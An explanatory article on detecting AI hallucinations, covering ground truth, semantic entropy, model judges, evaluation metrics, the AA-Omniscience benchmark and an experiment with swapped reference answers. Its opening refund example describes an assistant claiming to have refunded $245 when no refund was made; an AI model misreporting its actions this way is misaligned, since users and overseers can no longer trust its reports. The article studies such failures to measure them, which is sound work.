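# Detecting AI hallucinations with ground truth and with model judges

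## What a hallucination check compares, and why it needs ground truth

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their output is usually fluent but sometimes wrong. Researchers call a model's statement a hallucination when it is false, or when the evidence it should rest on does not support it. Detecting a hallucination means comparing the statement with something else, and what to compare it with depends on the claim. For example, an online shop's customer-service assistant might reply, "Refunds are allowed within 30 days, and I have refunded $245 to your card."

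The reply contains two claims. A reviewer tests the first with a content check, which compares a claim about the world or a document with facts or text. Here, the reviewer compares the claim with the time-limit clause in the shop's refund policy. The second needs an action check, which compares a system's claim to have done something with logs or the system's current state. If the payment record shows no $245 refund to that card, the claim is a false success. Checking only the policy would miss this failure, because an assistant can quote the policy perfectly and never send the money.

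The policy and the payment record serve here as ground truth, which is any record, document, answer or observation that settles whether a claim is right and is independent of the output under review. Independence matters because a second message from the assistant confirming the refund would come from the same source as the first, and so would add no evidence.

An assistant that can issue refunds is an agent, a language model connected to tools that let it act. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* that hallucination in agents includes erroneous operations as well as errors of language, and that it can begin at any step and carry over into later ones. Not every failed action is a hallucination. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe an agent told to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only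 buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent says it is clicking the Submit button, it has hallucinated, because the page has no such button. If it reads the page correctly but chooses a poor next step, it has made a planning error. By the same reasoning, an assistant that refunds the wrong order and accurately reports what it did has made a mistake but has not hallucinated.

### Falsehood and lack of support

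*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) defines hallucination as "false or unsupported content" that a model generates as if it were true. These are two different failings. Suppose the assistant adds that gift cards are refundable too, and the policy does not mention gift cards. The claim may well be true, if the shop's staff refund gift cards every day, but the document does not support it. Researchers who study automatic summaries have long counted such a sentence as a hallucination whether or not it is true.

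The two standards can conflict. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes faithfulness to a source from factuality about the world. Its example is a news item that misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989 (Taylor's Version)* as *1988*. A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful to the news item but false, and correcting the title to "1989" makes the summary true but unfaithful. The shop has the same problem if its website still displays a 30-day limit after management has cut it to 14 days.

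Liu and colleagues want evaluators to settle such disputes in advance by stating which reference world counts as true, which part of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. In their example, a model is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked for his address, the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has none. This answer is a hallucination if the reference is the passage, but correct if the reference is the real world. Their scheme labels every claim true, false or unknown, and only a false claim makes the output a hallucination. The gift-card sentence would count as unknown, so their definition is narrower than the one in summarization research.

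Their scheme leaves some hard choices to the evaluator, who has to split free text into separate claims without losing qualifiers, such as the "probably" in "refunds are probably allowed". The evaluator also has to choose a bounded, dated version of the reference, such as one snapshot of Wikipedia. But the demand is sound, because a published hallucination rate means little unless readers know which kind of error it counts and what reference the output was checked against.

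### Why the text alone cannot settle truth

Two shops could run the same assistant, and it could give a customer of each the refund sentence word for word. If one shop allows 30 days and the other allows 14, the sentence is true at only one of them. A reader or program that judges the sentence from its text alone must reach the same verdict in both cases, so it must be wrong in one.

Mason and Anand (2026) prove a version of this in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. Their example is the question of what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In world A the study exists, and an honest model reports its conclusion. In world B no such researcher exists, and an honest model says it does not know. Honesty here means giving the right response with probability at least 1 − ε. A model whose only input is the question gives each response with the same probability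 in both worlds. To be honest in both, it would have to give each of the two responses with probability at least 1 − ε. These probabilities add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which exceeds 1 whenever ε is below one half, so the model cannot be honest in both worlds.

Access to documents removes this obstacle, because the model's input then differs between the two worlds. Mason and Anand's second theorem shows that the supervisor who rewards the model's answers can face a similar obstacle. If verifying a fabrication takes more resources than the supervisor has available, the supervisor sees the same text in both worlds and gives the same reward, so training on that reward cannot teach the model to behave differently in them. Within the theorem, the solution is to devote enough resources to verification.

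Actual fabrications often leave traces, so it is a strong assumption that true and fabricated answers look identical. In Mason and Anand's tests on open models, response length alone separated fact from fabrication with an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and combinations of textual features never exceeded 0.70. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, worse than guessing, because it was highest on plausible fabrications. The spread of probability over possible next words, a signal from inside the computation, reached 0.757, though the relationship reversed for fabricated citations. Scores like these can help someone decide which answers to check first, but they are too weak to replace the check.

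A result from learning theory supports the same conclusion. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) consider a detector that reads an endless sequence of true statements and must eventually decide whether everything a model generates is true. They prove that this is exactly as hard as working out the full set of truths from examples, which is impossible for most collections of candidate sets. Intuitively, true examples alone often cannot rule out a larger set that also contains falsehoods. If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of candidate sets. The theorem therefore supports collecting labels, but its guarantee holds only in the limit, with no bound on how many labels the detector needs.

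### Repeated sampling as a substitute

One way around the cost of ground truth is to put the same question to the model several times. If training has left the model with no settled answer, the samples should scatter. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built an influential version of this idea. They sample ten answers and group together those that imply each other in both directions, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Then they compute the entropy of the groups:

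SE = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of the probability that falls in group c. In the simplest variant this is just the share of the answers. Suppose that ten samples of the refund answer give "30 days" six times, "14 days" three times and "60 days" once. With natural logarithms the entropy is about 0.90, and a high value marks the answer as suspect. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of zero. Averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790 at picking out wrong answers, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

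Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they state that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. If a model learned the shop's old 30-day limit in training, and the shop has since moved to 14 days, every sampled answer is "30 days", so the entropy is zero even though the answer is false.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated errors of this kind. They drew 15 more samples for each wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is no better than guessing and sometimes worse, and between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied from sample to sample. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

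Several other groups have run into the same problem. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports scores of 0.516 and 0.535 for agreement among samples on two models, counting only answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) studied what such detectors respond to by testing four of them on three benchmarks, using 16 older open models. In 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark, the scores differed significantly between answers that persisted when the prompt changed and answers that did not. The scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers in only six combinations.

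These are mostly small or old models, and newer ones usually reason, writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off and everything else fixed. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on a mathematics benchmark, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The models were also wrong less often, with the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct falling by a factor of 2.7. Reasoning therefore leaves fewer errors to find, but it makes disagreement among samples less useful for detecting those that remain.

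Agreement between different models is somewhat better evidence that an answer is correct than a model's agreement with itself. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made self-consistent errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports more overlap on graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of the shared questions, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice what chance predicts. The two tests differ a good deal, since Tan and colleagues required free-text answers to match on every sample, while Ding compared the most common letter on a few dozen questions. Still, shared errors are common enough that a second model's agreement does little to show that an answer is correct.

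Sampling is still useful for deciding which answers need review. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* that it needs no answer key or documents, so it can run on live answers, whereas comparison with ground-truth texts typically happens before a system goes into use. In their tests, scores based on sampling or on word probabilities consistently beat models that graded an answer's correctness unaided. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, it was still wrong 48% of the time. Yet a rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed needed 60% fewer samples for the same error rate. So the shop has good reason to send a policy answer to a human when the samples disagree, but agreement alone is not enough to trust one. Sampling cannot show whether the $245 refund went through, because generating the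 sentence ten more times doesn't check the payment system.

### Four kinds of ground truth

Ground truth comes in four main forms, which differ in price and in what they miss.

| Ground truth | In the refund example | Main cost | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key: stored correct answers to a set of questions | A test question on the time limit, with "30 days" as its reference answer | Experts must write and maintain it | Covers only the questions someone wrote; some entries are wrong or too rigid |
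| Source document | The refund policy | Low if the document exists; someone must still read it for each claim | The document may be outdated, mistaken or silent |
| Outside evidence | Consumer law, or the shop's public announcements | A new search for each claim | Searches miss things, and sources disagree |
| System record | The payment record | Access and engineering at the start, little per check | Covers only what the system logs |

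Any of the four can be flawed. Ding found a question for which the answer key lists option B but all four models in the comparison answered D. The models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which. Matching answers too rigidly is a milder fault. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the reference answer for the launch of BSkyB's digital service is 1998, and the model answered 1 October 1998. A strict comparison would penalize the more precise answer. System records can also be incomplete, as when a log shows that the assistant requested a refund but the bank's refusal is recorded in a different system.

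Which of the four to use depends on the claim. The time limit has to be checked against the policy, and the $245 against the payment record. Open-ended questions have no single complete reference, so Liu and colleagues accept that evaluators measure an answer's consistency with a chosen source instead of its absolute truth.

### Three jobs for a model judge

A check must also compare the output with the ground truth, thousands of times for a busy system. Expert reviewers do this well, but they are expensive and slow, and they sometimes disagree. Before language models, the automatic alternative was to count shared words, as the metrics BLEU and ROUGE do for translations and summaries. These counts can give a correct output a low score and a wrong one a high score. "Customers may return items for up to thirty days" shares almost no words with "Refunds are allowed within 30 days", though it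 gives the same limit. Inserting "not" before "allowed" reverses the meaning of the second sentence, but nearly every word still matches the original.

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, trace the appeal of model judges to this dilemma. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output, a practice known as LLM-as-judge, and it promises the scale of a word count with some of a human reader's grasp of meaning. Their formal definition is short:

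E ← P(x ⊕ C)

The judge P receives the output x joined to a context C and returns an evaluation E, such as a score or a pass. The evaluator's choice of C determines which of three jobs the judge does.

In the first job, the evaluator supplies the truth and the judge compares the reply with it. The shop gives the judge its refund policy along with the reply and asks whether they match. When the supplied truth is a correct answer, this is called reference-based judging. The judge has to read carefully, and its mistakes come from misreading or failing to follow instructions.

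A judge can also have to find the truth itself. It receives the reply and a search tool, looks for the shop's current policy, and compares the reply with it. Qi and colleagues describe collecting evidence and comparing as separate stages, and each adds its own errors. If the judge retrieves last year's policy, its verdict may be wrong even if it makes no mistake in the comparison.

The judge's remaining job is to stand in for the truth. It receives only the question and the reply, and grades the reply from its parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights during training. This reference-free judging is the easiest kind to set up, but the argument about text applies to it most strongly. Without the policy, a judge can establish that 30 days is a common refund period, but not that this shop offers it. It also has no way to check the $245. It can better assess claims about general knowledge,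 but it may have learned the same misconceptions as the model under review.

### Measuring a judge against ground truth

To learn how far to trust a judge, an evaluator runs it on outputs that ground truth has already settled. Suppose that the shop's staff check 100 replies against the policy and the payment record and find 80 correct and 20 incorrect. A model judge then grades the same 100, with these results:

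| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Incorrect replies | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The agreement rate is the share of items on which the judge and the ground truth give the same label. Here it is 76 + 8 out of 100, or 84%, which is only four percentage points higher than a judge would score by passing every reply without reading it.

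Sensitivity and specificity expose the weakness by treating the two rows separately. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, here 76 of 80, or 95%. Specificity is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects, here 8 of 20, or 40%. This judge rarely troubles a good reply, and it lets through more than half of the bad ones. (Some papers treat the hallucination as the positive case, which swaps the two names.)

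Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for luck. The judge passes 88% of all replies, and 80% of replies are correct, so by chance alone both labels would be favourable 0.88 × 0.80 = 70.4% of the time. Both would be unfavourable 0.12 × 0.20 = 2.4% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 72.8%, and kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the judge covers:

κ = (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728) ≈ 0.41

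A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The judge that passes everything gets 0, despite its 80% agreement. Agreement rates also depend on the mix of cases, so rates from two different sets of outputs are hard to compare. If half the replies were incorrect, the other judge would agree with ground truth only 67.5% of the time, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

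AUROC suits detectors that give a graded score, as semantic entropy does. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting half. The pass-or-reject judge in the table is a crude example. Given one random incorrect reply and one random correct reply, the judge rejects the incorrect one and passes the correct one with probability 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. It gives both the same label with probability 0.59, and half of that is 0.295, so the AUROC is 0.38 + 0.295 = 0.675. For a graded detector, AUROC summarizes the ranking over every possible cutoff, but whoever deploys the detector still has to choose the cutoff for rejecting a reply.

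## Grading short factual answers against an answer key

An answer key takes a lot of work to write but is easy to reuse, because a program can ask every new model the same questions and compare the replies with the key. This check measures whether replies are false, not whether they are unsupported.

In late 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, an influential test of this kind. Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 short questions on subjects from geography to TV shows, each with one indisputable answer, and a grading model labels every reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers chose questions that were hard for GPT-4, and both GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50%. They kept to single facts because a long reply can contain dozens of claims, which makes it much harder to grade. This left open whether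 a model that improves on short questions also improves in longer text.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports wrong reference answers, duplicate questions and a tilt towards certain topics in the original SimpleQA set. When a reference answer was wrong, a model that gave the true answer lost credit. The paper filters and reworks the set down to 1,000 questions and improves the grader's instructions.

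### How AA-Omniscience makes its questions

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a larger test of professional knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, so each reference answer comes from a published text rather than the model's memory. People then reviewed the agent's output.

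The agent also revised or discarded weak questions. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer is a detail of one web page rather than a fact about Python. Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard. They acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may suit models from the same family.

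### What the grader does

The models under test get no documents or search tools. They are told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. A grading model then receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns one of four labels. This reference-based judging works only if the grader follows the key rather than its own answer. For example, one question is about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8.

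| Label | When it applies | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The reply matches or contains the reference answer | 24.8 |
| Partially correct | The reply is accurate but at the wrong level of detail | 25 |
| Incorrect | The reply contradicts the reference answer or differs in meaning | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | The reply gives no answer or admits not knowing | Not certain without checking a source |

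A hedged answer counts as an abstention. In one of the grader's worked examples, a model responds that it does not know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the label is still "not attempted". A hedged answer therefore receives neither a penalty nor credit.

The instructions are less consistent about numbers. They tell the grader to accept 100.2 million when the reference answer is 100 million, because the two agree to the last significant figure of the reference. By that rule 28.1 should match 28, but a worked example marks it only partially correct because it is too detailed. The rule should also reject 1.75 metres when the reference answer is 1.73, but another example accepts it. In borderline cases like these, the label depends partly on which model does the grading.

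Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives, including GPT-5. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the grader for this test and two others to GPT-5.6 Luna, citing strong agreement with human judgment. Most models' scores on the company's overall Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, shifted by less than a point. That is reassuring, though it mainly shows that the old and new graders agree with each other. Neither the paper nor the August announcement reports how often the grader agrees with humans, or its sensitivity and specificity, so outsiders cannot work out how many labels are wrong.

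### The hallucination rate

Let c be the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Correct answers do not appear in the formula, which makes the rate easy to misread. Suppose that two models each answer 100 questions, with no partially correct replies:

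| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90 | 6 | 4 | 6/10 = 60% |
| Model D | 40 | 12 | 48 | 12/60 = 20% |

Model C's rate is three times as high as Model D's, but Model D gives twice as many wrong answers. The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. C guesses on most of these and D abstains on most of them, but D has six times as many. The expected share of wrong answers across all questions is the rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly, which is 0.60 × 0.10 = 6% for C and 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% for D.

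The rate also becomes less stable as models improve, because it is calculated from fewer questions. If a more lenient grader relabelled two wrong answers from each model as partially correct, C's rate would fall from 60% to 40%, while D's would fall only from 20% to about 17%.

### The overall index

To combine knowledge and restraint in one number, Artificial Analysis adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives nothing for an abstention or a partially correct reply:

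index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Model C scores 84 and Model D scores 28. This score is the Omniscience Index in the paper and the Net Score in the current version of the test.

Under this scoring, a model with probability q of being right expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points from answering and zero from abstaining, so it should answer only if q is above one half. On a test that counts only correct answers, guessing never lowers the score. Jackson and colleagues also consider a penalty of half a point, which would lower the threshold to one third. But the models' instructions do not give the size of the penalty, so a model has to set its own threshold.

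*AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) reported that all but three of 36 models gave more wrong answers than right ones when the test appeared in November 2025. A model that declined every question would have scored zero, which would have placed it fourth. The model that abstained most often did so on 58% of the questions.

### Results from autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 of the test on October 27. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's methodology page. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

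The table lists each model's results and its effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. The September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October figures from the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the December figures from its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

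| Model (effort) | Version and date | Correct | Hallucination rate | Index | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1.0, September | 50% | 15% | 42 | about 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 1.0, September | 63% | 51% | 43 | about 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1.1, October | 48% | 4% | 46 | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1, October | 58% | 11% | 54 | about 5% |
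| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1.1, October | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1, December | 79% | about 57% | 67 | about 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best index. It has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it gets more questions right. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked second to Fable 5.2 in the share of questions answered correctly.

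Models with similar index scores can behave very differently. In September, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were one point apart on the index, although Astra gave more than twice as many wrong answers, which it offset with more right ones. Argon is much the better choice for anyone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one, as a pharmacist checking a dose might.

Some reports give Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate as 11%, while Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives 4.2% without stating the effort setting. The gap comes from that setting, since Artificial Analysis lists 11% for high effort and 4% for medium effort, which matches Voss's figure after rounding. Voss also misreads the rate as meaning that the model hallucinates 4.2% of the time. The rate excludes every question that Carbon answered correctly, so its share of wrong answers among all questions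 is smaller.

Gemini 4 Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% in four weeks at the same effort setting, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. Artificial Analysis does not explain Argon's drop. The questions changed during those four weeks, so the drop is not evidence that the model improved.

The highest index score rose from 4.8 in November 2025, for Claude 4.1 Opus, to 67 a year later, even though most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original. Nearly all of the gain came from answering more questions correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 48%, so the leading model of late 2026 gets far more questions right but is no more likely to abstain when it can't answer correctly.

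A model that can answer few questions correctly can also have a low hallucination rate if it declines to answer the rest. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%. Artificial Analysis listed another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, at 1% on an older version of the leaderboard.

### Errors in the key

The original version contained some erroneous questions, which Artificial Analysis corrected for version 1.1. Such errors distort the hallucination rate more as models get better. Suppose 2 of the 100 reference answers are wrong, and a perfect model answers every question truthfully. The grader marks 98 answers correct and 2 incorrect. With no abstentions, the hallucination rate is 2/2, or 100%, even though the model said nothing false. A model that knew only half the answers would have about one correct answer marked incorrect, and its rate would hardly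 change.

Strong models can help find the bad entries in an answer key. When several of them give the same answer and it differs from the key, as in the question Ding found, an editor has a reason to recheck the source. The people who recheck the entry can also make mistakes.

Publishing the key would let outsiders look for errors too, but developers could then train models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. Artificial Analysis compromises by publishing a sample. When version 1.1 appeared, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. The public sample is therefore a fair guide to models' scores on the rest, but nobody outside the company can check the private reference answers.

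### Answers that change with time

A correct key can also go out of date. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SimpleQA's designers tried to prevent this by requiring reference answers that should not change over time. The test of stored knowledge in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has a similar rule, accepting permanent facts and questions tied to a date, such as who was US president in 1995. AA-Omniscience puts dates and version numbers into its questions for the same purpose, but it also favours recent information, which makes outdated answers harder to prevent. One example in its grading instructions asks about a setting in the programming language Python, in "CPython 3.8 or later". A future release could rename the setting and make the reference answer wrong.

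Fixing the date keeps an answer key valid, but it leaves out many questions people ask, such as what a shop's refund limit is today. If the shop cuts the limit from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the key, the grader will fail the correct reply and pass the outdated one.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff compared the repeated answers to 22 questions with benchmark answers by hand, without a model judge. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and asylum support. Many of the answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Where rules differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom, several models gave one nation's rule as if it applied everywhere. An answer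 key for such questions therefore has to specify a place as well as a date.

The daily repetition also shows whether a chatbot's answers are consistent. A chatbot that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday passes or fails a one-day test depending on the day, so Full Fact scores consistency separately. AA-Omniscience asks each question once. This has little effect on its totals, since the index barely moved in ten repeat runs on a sample of models, but a stable total over thousands of questions doesn't show that the answer to any one of them is stable. The drawback of Full Fact's close reading is that 22 questions are too few to estimate a general error rate.

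### What short questions leave out

A model that gives Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that may still write a different date in an account of his life. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested 16 models with 600 queries, asking for the same facts one at a time and as parts of a more complex request, and found that the answers differed systematically. Accuracy also depended on where in the longer request a fact came up, and correct or incorrect answers tended to come in runs. SimpleQA's designers had left open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones. These results mean that a good score on short questions is weak evidence that a long report is accurate.

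Other features of AA-Omniscience have the opposite effect. Its questions are hard by design, and the models cannot look anything up, so they probably err more often on the test than they would on everyday questions with a search tool. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries such as the United States and Britain. Jackson and colleagues caution that their comparison of models may not hold for questions of a different difficulty. A hallucination rate of 50% on this test therefore does not mean that a chatbot will invent half of what it tells an ordinary user.

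## When a judge overrides the answer key it was given

A reference answer usually helps a judge a lot. On 500 pairs from HaluEval QA, a set of questions with one correct answer each, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a judge with only the question and the reply had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.645, compared with 0.919 when the reference answer was added. But what the judge learned in training may contradict the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created such contradictions by putting false answers in the key.

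### The swapped-reference experiment

One of their questions asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference answer is Shere Khan. Lee and colleagues swapped it for the actor Bing Russell, and had GPT-4o write a reply to match each name. Two references and two replies make four pairings. The judge's instructions are to grade by the reference, so each pairing has a known right verdict:

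| Reference given to the judge | Reply | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan (original) | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan (original) | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell (swapped) | Bing Russell | Correct |
| Bing Russell (swapped) | Shere Khan | Incorrect |

With either reference, the judge has one reply to pass and one to reject, so its accuracy is the average of its sensitivity and its specificity. Lee and colleagues then measure how far accuracy falls after the swap:

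gap = accuracy with the original key − accuracy with the swapped key

A judge that always follows the key has a gap of zero. So does a judge that rejects every reply, because it scores 50% with either key. A judge that ignores the key and passes whatever is true scores 100% with the original key and 0% with the swapped one, a gap of 100 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues produced the false answers in several ways. For a random swap, they used another answer of the same type from the same question set, such as another person's name. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake that someone might really make, such as naming Jens Lehmann instead of Gianluigi Buffon as best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup. For a popularity swap, they used either a very famous person or a very obscure one. For these three kinds, they kept only false answers that contradicted the judges' knowledge. For the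 last kind, they took a question that the judge got wrong and put the judge's answer in the key, so the key matched the judge's mistaken belief.

### Results for 13 judges

Lee and colleagues used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. The judges used SimpleQA's grading instructions, which many other tests have adopted. In the random-swap test, every judge scored at least 92% with the original key. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, after the swap.

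| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.7 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 91.5 | 85.2 | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 83.5 | 58.3 | 95.9 | 86.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74.3 | 57.2 | 83.7 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 56.7 | 86.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.9 | 56.5 | 85.4 | 73.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 74.5 | 54.7 | 86.7 | 75.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 59 | 49.8 | 70.9 | 64.3 |
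| Qwen-3-30B | 69.7 | 49.3 | 86.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 66.4 | 45.7 | 87.5 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.8 | 44.2 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.2 | 36.2 | 85.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 69.8 | 35.1 | 90.0 | 77.2 |

On SciQ, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Qwen-3-30B from 98.6% to 49.3%. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B fell much less, from 99.0% to 85.2%, and GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. SciQ produced the largest drop for every judge except GPT-5. Lee and colleagues suggest that training fixes scientific facts firmly in a model, whereas a "who" question still makes sense with a different name as its answer.

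Judges with poor scores failed in different ways. These are the two pairings with a swapped key on SciQ, where perfect grading would give 100% in both columns:

| Judge | Passes the reply that matches the false key | Rejects the true reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

Nine of the 13 judges did worse when the reply matched the false key. GPT-4o rejected nearly everything, including replies that agreed with the key. Qwen-2.5-72B passed most of the true replies, so it was closer to grading from its own knowledge. The small reasoning model mostly passed both replies, even though they contradict each other.

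Plausible swaps lowered scores less. With them, GPT-4o scored 77.1% on SciQ and Qwen-3-30B scored 72.6%. The judges also often made a different kind of error. Llama-3.3-70B passed 94.1% of the replies that matched the false key but rejected only 63.5% of the true ones.

### Why the judges ignored the key

When the false reference was the judge's own answer, the gap on NQ-Open nearly disappeared. The judges can therefore carry out the grading procedure, and Lee and colleagues conclude that they fail because they rely on parametric knowledge. The result also suggests that a reference that contradicts the judge's answer is not enough to cause the failure. The original key contradicts the judge on these questions, yet the judges did about as well with it. A model's knowledge is probably weak on questions it gets wrong, so it follows the reference.

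Other results fit this explanation. Every judge showed larger gaps with famous false names, such as Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, than with obscure ones. Gaps were small on FreshQA's questions about fast-changing facts and larger on its questions about permanent facts. Lee and colleagues also read 50 cases that GPT-4o graded correctly at first but incorrectly when asked to reason step by step. In all 50, GPT-4o put outside knowledge above the reference in its written reasoning. For the Mowgli question, it wrote that the reference was wrong and failed the reply for repeating it.

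### Whether stronger judges do better

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not remove the problem, which they call a fundamental limitation of model judges. Their results support the narrower claim that the failure is severe in many models that evaluators have used as judges, but not common to all of them. Size alone has no consistent effect. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, larger judges did worse on SciQ but better on PopQA, while the 70B version of Llama-3.1 beat the 8B version on all four sets. But GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points in any of its eight tests with random and plausible swaps. Both reasoning models also beat their ordinary versions on every set after a random swap, and the larger of the two did far better than the smaller.

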